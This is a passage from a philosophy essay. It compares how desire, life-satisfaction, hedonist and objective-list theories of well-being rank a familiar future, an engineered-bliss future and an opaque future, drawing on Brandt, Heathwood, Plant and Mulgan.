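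Every advisor who ranks the suffering future below the familiar one will support policy A, however strong that preference is, because the policy only moves one percentage point of probability from the first to the second. Policy B reduces the chance of suffering by just as much, but it also makes the bliss future ten points more likely and the unchanged future ten points less likely. On the woman's scores, policy B is worse than no policy. She gains 0.1 from the familiar future and 0.1 from avoiding suffering, but loses 0.3 from replacing the unchanged future with the bliss future. If she thought the suffering future was ten times as bad, she would support policy B. The man would support it on either set of scores.

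Many policies that would affect the far future probably resemble policy B. For example, research that ends disease might also make it easier to engineer minds. The advisors could agree about which diseases to cure and still disagree about whether to fund the research. A partial ranking of futures therefore settles fewer choices than the table of ten pairs suggests, unless the advisors also agree about how much worse some futures are than others.

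We might avoid settling the disputed pairs now by keeping them open, as Yudkowsky recommends. Suppose people bring about the familiar future for a thousand years and then decide whether to move on. If the bliss future would last a million years, the enchanted man loses only 0.1% of it by waiting, and the horrified woman gets at least a thousand years of what she wants. Both could reasonably prefer this to gambling now on which of them gets their way. But the people who make the later decision will have grown up in the familiar future, and they may be even less willing than the woman to give it up. The man should therefore consider how likely they are to choose bliss as well as how long he would have to wait.

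## What other theories of the good say about the same futures

Ideal advisor theories leave open whether the bliss future is better than the familiar one. If another theory could settle the question, the enchanted man and the horrified woman would not need to wait a thousand years. But leaving it open counts against ideal advisor theories much less if other theories also leave it open, or settle it in a way that few people can accept.

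Hedonism counts only how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experiences are. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for us whether or not we want them. Other rivals appeal to people's attitudes, as ideal advisor theories do, but use the attitudes people actually have. These are all theories of what is good for a person, so ranking futures with them requires the same further assumptions about equal concern and adding up lives. To keep population size out of the comparison, suppose the three futures contain equal numbers of equally long lives. Suppose also that the best future is the one whose lives are best for those who live them.

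### Taking wants as they are

The most direct way to avoid the problems of an ideal advisor is to drop the advisor and keep the person's actual desires. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, opposes what he describes as a consensus that only corrected desires determine a person's good. One argument for correcting desires is that false beliefs make people want the wrong things. Murphy replies that the simple theory can handle such cases. As Heathwood reports, he denies that there are any merely instrumental desires, so if Murphy is right, the thirsty man never wanted the bleach.

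Another argument is that we should ignore desires caused by false beliefs, but Murphy sees no reason to. Suppose a girl takes up the violin because she wrongly believes her grandmother played it, and comes to love playing for its own sake. If she later learns the truth, we would not conclude that playing had never been good for her.

To rank futures, we also have to decide whose wants to use. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, distinguishes the object of a desire from its target, the person for whose sake we have it. A father can want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. If a person's good depends only on what she wants for her own sake, the retired teacher's wish for the familiar future does not count, and we have to use the inhabitants' wants instead.

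The inhabitants of the bliss future want one thing very strongly and always get it. People in the familiar future want many things, some of which conflict, and are sometimes disappointed. So the bliss future probably ranks higher. The makers of the opaque future also get what they want, but nobody alive knows how strongly they would want it, or how to compare the strength of their wants with ours.

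Theories that add up satisfied desires also imply that creating a new desire and satisfying it can improve a life. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* illustrates this with a case from Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections give no pleasure, the desire is painful only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and you have a lifetime supply. You will satisfy a very strong desire every day, so such a theory implies that your life has improved. Designers could therefore also make a future count as better by giving people strong desires that are easy to satisfy.

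Parfit's alternative counts only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or part of it considered as a whole. Thinking about their lives this way, most people would not want to be addicts. Plant argues that this theory gives the same verdicts as the life satisfaction theory, on which a person's well-being consists in her judgement of how her life is going overall, and that the two may be the same theory. Social scientists often measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Plant thinks the theory is attractive because it lets each person decide what makes her own life go well, but he rejects it.

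On the life satisfaction theory, the bliss future does badly. People in the familiar future would presumably give their lives high scores, and the makers of the opaque future may too, since they think highly of their work. But the inhabitants of the bliss future may never consider how their lives are going. If they make no judgement, they have no life satisfaction, however wonderful they feel. Their designers could fix this by adding a single thought to each mind, a permanent conviction that its life deserves a 10. On this theory, the bliss future would then go from last place to first, or at least joint first, which is hard to believe when almost nothing else about those lives would have changed.

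### The lexicon and the bicycle

Brandt came to think that satisfying desires is an unworkable aim, because desires change. In *Two Concepts of Utility*, Brandt (1982) imagines choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle, which cost about the same, for his son's twentieth birthday. He supposes that we know how strongly the son wants each throughout his life.

| Son's age | Desire for the bicycle | Desire for the lexicon |
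|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 | 10 | 0 |
| 19 until some time after 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Afterwards | 5 | 1 |

Suppose his enthusiasm for Greek ends on his twenty-first birthday and he dies on his eightieth. If we multiply the strength of each desire by the number of years he has it, the bicycle wins by 435 to 89. If we count only the years from his twentieth birthday, it wins by 300 to 74. If we count only what he wants on the day, the lexicon wins by 15 to 5.

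Brandt objects to every way of counting desires. If we add them up over the whole life, what the son wanted at eight affects what we should give him at twenty, and a desire counts even for years when he never thought of it. It seems more sensible to ignore past desires, but Brandt doesn't see how a desire theorist could justify this. We can ignore past happiness because nothing we do now will change it, but we can still satisfy a past desire, since a desire theory requires only that the wanted thing happens. Brandt's example, from Parfit and James Griffin, is a sceptic who for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but who weakens at the end, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. Some people would be uncomfortable about ignoring what he wanted for all those years.

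Ignoring later desires is no better. A couple may badly want an expensive wedding and spend the next thirty years wishing they had bought furniture. But we can't let the last desires decide everything either. A man might love something for decades and then, shortly before his death, wish he had led a spartan life of intellectual achievement instead. Brandt does not think we were wrong to give him what he loved.

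Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, points out that a fully informed person could still change what she wants for its own sake, so Brandt's objection applies to ideal advisors too. Heathwood counts a desire only if the person has it when he gets what he wants. His example is someone who always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday but comes to prefer easy listening a week beforehand. On this view, playing rock and roll would do him no good. This gives the desire theorist a principled reason to ignore past desires, so the son should get the bicycle.

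Heathwood also requires that the person believe he is getting what he wants. This avoids the implausible result that a stranger's recovery, which we wanted but never hear about, makes our own lives better. But it implies that if someone steals the son's bicycle, the son is no worse off until he notices.

Brandt allows that a desire theorist could limit the theory to cases in which desires are roughly stable, and say that these cases matter most in practice. This may be reasonable when we are choosing gifts, but it helps much less with the three futures, because choosing between them also means choosing which desires will exist. Heathwood's version of the desire theory applies to the futures because it counts each inhabitant's desires while she has them. But it favours the bliss future, whose inhabitants always want the pleasure they are feeling and always know that they have it.

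### Happiness and the bliss future

Brandt's own solution was to give up desire satisfaction and aim at happiness. He holds that a person enjoys an experience if and only if it makes her want to continue or repeat it for its own sake. To choose between two acts, we draw a curve of how much happier or less happy she would be at each future moment under one act than under the other, and compare the area above zero with the area below it. If the choice affects many people, we add their curves.

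This method clearly favours the bliss future over the familiar one, and present people can know this without consulting an advisor, because the bliss future is described as intensely pleasant. Brandt mentions a refinement that would discount enjoyment that depends on a mistake, as when a man enjoys a conversation because he wrongly thinks the other person respects him. But this would hardly affect the bliss future, because its inhabitants' enjoyment does not depend on their beliefs.

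The opaque future is harder to rank. If its makers have no experiences, hedonism implies that their lives contain nothing good and that the familiar future is better. If they do have experiences, the ranking depends largely on what pleasure is. On Brandt's definition, a mind whose experience of its work makes it want to go on is enjoying itself, even if a visitor sees nothing that looks like enjoyment. If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling, the makers might never have it, or might have it and not care. Heathwood doubts that such a feeling would be good for someone who had no interest in it. So hedonism gives the opaque future a definite rank, but present people lack the facts to work it out.

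Many people will think that hedonism ranks the other two futures in the wrong order. Plant describes a poor, miserable artist who would be happier as an accountant but firmly judges that his life goes better if he keeps painting. Hedonism implies that he is wrong, whatever his reasons. Similarly, if the horrified woman would rather live in the familiar future with her quarrelsome sister than feel engineered bliss, hedonism implies that she is wrong about what would be good for her.

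Brandt defends hedonism partly on the grounds that many philosophers have thought only experience can be worthwhile in itself, and partly on the grounds that every desire for something for its own sake arises from past pleasure. Even if the psychological claim is true, it doesn't seem to support hedonism. The woman may have come to love her sister because they had fun together as children, but she now wants her sister to be safe, and she would not be content with a pleasant delusion that her sister was safe.

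Heathwood thinks the best version of desire theory and the best version of hedonism are the same theory, because pleasure is the state of wanting something and believing that one has it. Brandt anticipated a similar suggestion. He thought that his theory was not, strictly speaking, a desire theory, because it assigns value to experiences that people want to continue, but he called this a fine point. If Heathwood is right, anyone who rejects hedonism because of the bliss future should also reject the most plausible theory based on actual desires.

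### Goods that do not depend on wanting

Someone who thinks the inhabitants of the bliss future are missing out without knowing it may prefer an objective list theory. The list might include knowledge, love and friendship as well as pleasure. Most people who accept such a list would rank the familiar future higher, because it has all four goods and the bliss future has only pleasure. However, listing these goods does not settle how much each one counts, and a sufficiently intense pleasure might outweigh the other three.

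In *What Is Good for the Distant Future?* (2014), Tim Mulgan argues that we need objective goods to make sense of what we owe to people in the distant future. He supposes that our civilization will end, as others have, and that people will live in the same places long afterwards. If their good consists in getting what they want, we should try not to deprive them of it. But we have no idea what they will want. They may prefer virtual reality to rainforests, an example he takes from Peter Singer, and wish we had put our energy into better computer games. If they have never known a stable climate and cannot imagine one, it is hard to see how they could want it.

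This ignorance doesn't show that desire theories are false. We also don't know which diseases people will have in a thousand years, but their health will still depend on how well they can treat those diseases. Mulgan's stronger argument is about manipulation. Singer came to accept that we cannot escape our obligations to future people by changing their minds or surroundings so that they never want the good things they have lost. An objective list explains why we can't, because minds designed to be indifferent to friendship still lack something good, and their designers cannot make up for it by giving them stronger desires for something else.

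Mulgan also thinks that objective goods help us weigh present people's interests against those of future people. Suppose one person flies across the world to drink cheap alcohol in the sun, and another makes the same flight to see a dying parent. The first may want his trip more. But when we ask which of them should give up the flight for people in the distant future, we look at what each trip is for, not how strongly each traveller wants it.

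But it is not clear that one list applies to every kind of mind, and Mulgan writes mainly about what makes *human* lives go well. Most octopuses live alone, and few people think an octopus's life goes badly because it has no friends. If what is good for a creature depends on its nature, perhaps pleasure is the only item on the list for the inhabitants of the bliss future, and they have as much of it as anyone could. An objectivist could reply that it is worse to create minds of such a limited kind, but this is a claim about whether it is good that such lives exist, not about what is good for those who live them.

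A familiar list of goods ranks the opaque future last, because that future contains none of them in a form we could recognise. But Mulgan advises utilitarians to be suspicious of theories that favour their own interests or make things easy for them. He applies this to preference theories, since we know our own preferences much better than anyone else's. A list of things that present people enjoy seems at least as suspicious, since it ranks the future most like the present first. The list may be incomplete, in which case the opaque future could rank anywhere.

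Mulgan also cannot simply rely on the intuition that friendship and rainforests are valuable. He says that his thought experiment is not evidence, and that utilitarian philosophers lack a convincing account of when appeals to intuition are rational. He ends by leaving open whether we can understand objective goods without knowing what makes them valuable, and perhaps what the human story is for.

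In a later article, *How should utilitarians think about the future?*, Mulgan (2017) proposes that utilitarians ask what moral code we should teach the next generation. He wants a theory that can adapt to many kinds of future, from ones broken by climate change to digital and virtual ones. The question of what to teach may be easier, since a good code for our children doesn't require a complete list of goods. But we still have to decide whether to teach them to value friendship for its own sake or only for as long as people happen to want it.

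### The informed self as evidence

People who believe in objective goods need some way to identify them. They might consult an informed self, while denying that its wants *make* anything good. Enoch's challenge would then no longer apply, because improving that self's knowledge would make its wants a more reliable guide to what is good, just as charging a watch makes it a more reliable guide to the time.

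Several other problems become easier. We can treat order effects, like those that divided Ines's two advisors, as errors and try to correct for them. If 1% of informed people want others to suffer, we can say that they are mistaken, which we could not do if everyone's informed wants had equal authority. It is also no longer suspect to expect information to remove desires for worthless things. And an advisor need not be a version of the person it advises, any more than a doctor has to be a version of her patient. So we no longer have to choose between an advisor who understands the opaque future and one who has authority for present people, because only understanding matters.

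The drawback is that we now need a reason to think the advisor is reliable. We can check an advisor's judgments about familiar goods against what most people think after long experience. But this is little evidence that the advisor is right about goods nobody has experienced, since reliability about familiar goods may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

Cases in which a good was once unfamiliar are encouraging, but they may be limited evidence. People who learn to read as adults are usually very glad they did, although they could not have known beforehand what novels were like. But those of us who think they are right can also read, and people tend to approve of the changes that shaped them, so our agreement may not be independent support for their judgment.

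It also matters how often the advisor would approve of something worthless. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the opaque future is good, and that a fully informed advisor would be 90% likely to approve of it if it is. If the advisor would be only 10% likely to approve of a worthless future, its approval should raise our confidence to 90%. But if the changes that let it understand the opaque goods would make it love almost anything it studied, it might be 80% likely to approve of a worthless future, and its approval should raise our confidence only to about 53%. If ten such advisors approved independently, our confidence should rise to about 76%. But if the same enhancement process produced all ten, their agreement might be no stronger evidence than the approval of one.

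An advisor who has felt the bliss can tell us reliably how pleasant it is, but her preference for it is weak evidence of its value, because almost anyone would prefer pleasure that intense after feeling it. We would do better to rely on her for the facts and use another theory to judge the value, although hedonism and a list of familiar goods would lead us to opposite conclusions.

The table sets out where each theory places the three futures.

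| Theory | Familiar | Bliss | Opaque | Could present people know this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal advisor as definition | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Only where advisors would agree |
| Actual desires | Probably below bliss | Probably above familiar | Unknown | Not for the opaque future, since we can't compare strengths of desire |
| Life satisfaction | High | Last, or first if designers add the right judgement | High if the makers are satisfied with their lives | Only if they knew how the inhabitants would judge their lives |
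| Hedonism | Below bliss | Above familiar | Below familiar if its makers feel nothing; otherwise unknown | Yes for familiar and bliss |
| List of familiar goods | First, unless pleasure outweighs the rest | Second, with the same exception | Last | Yes, if they have the right list |
| List that may be incomplete | Above bliss, with the same exception | Below familiar, with the same exception | Unknown | Not for the opaque future |
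| Informed self as evidence | Fairly good evidence | Good evidence of how it feels, weak evidence of its value | Very weak evidence | Only as far as advisors are reliable |
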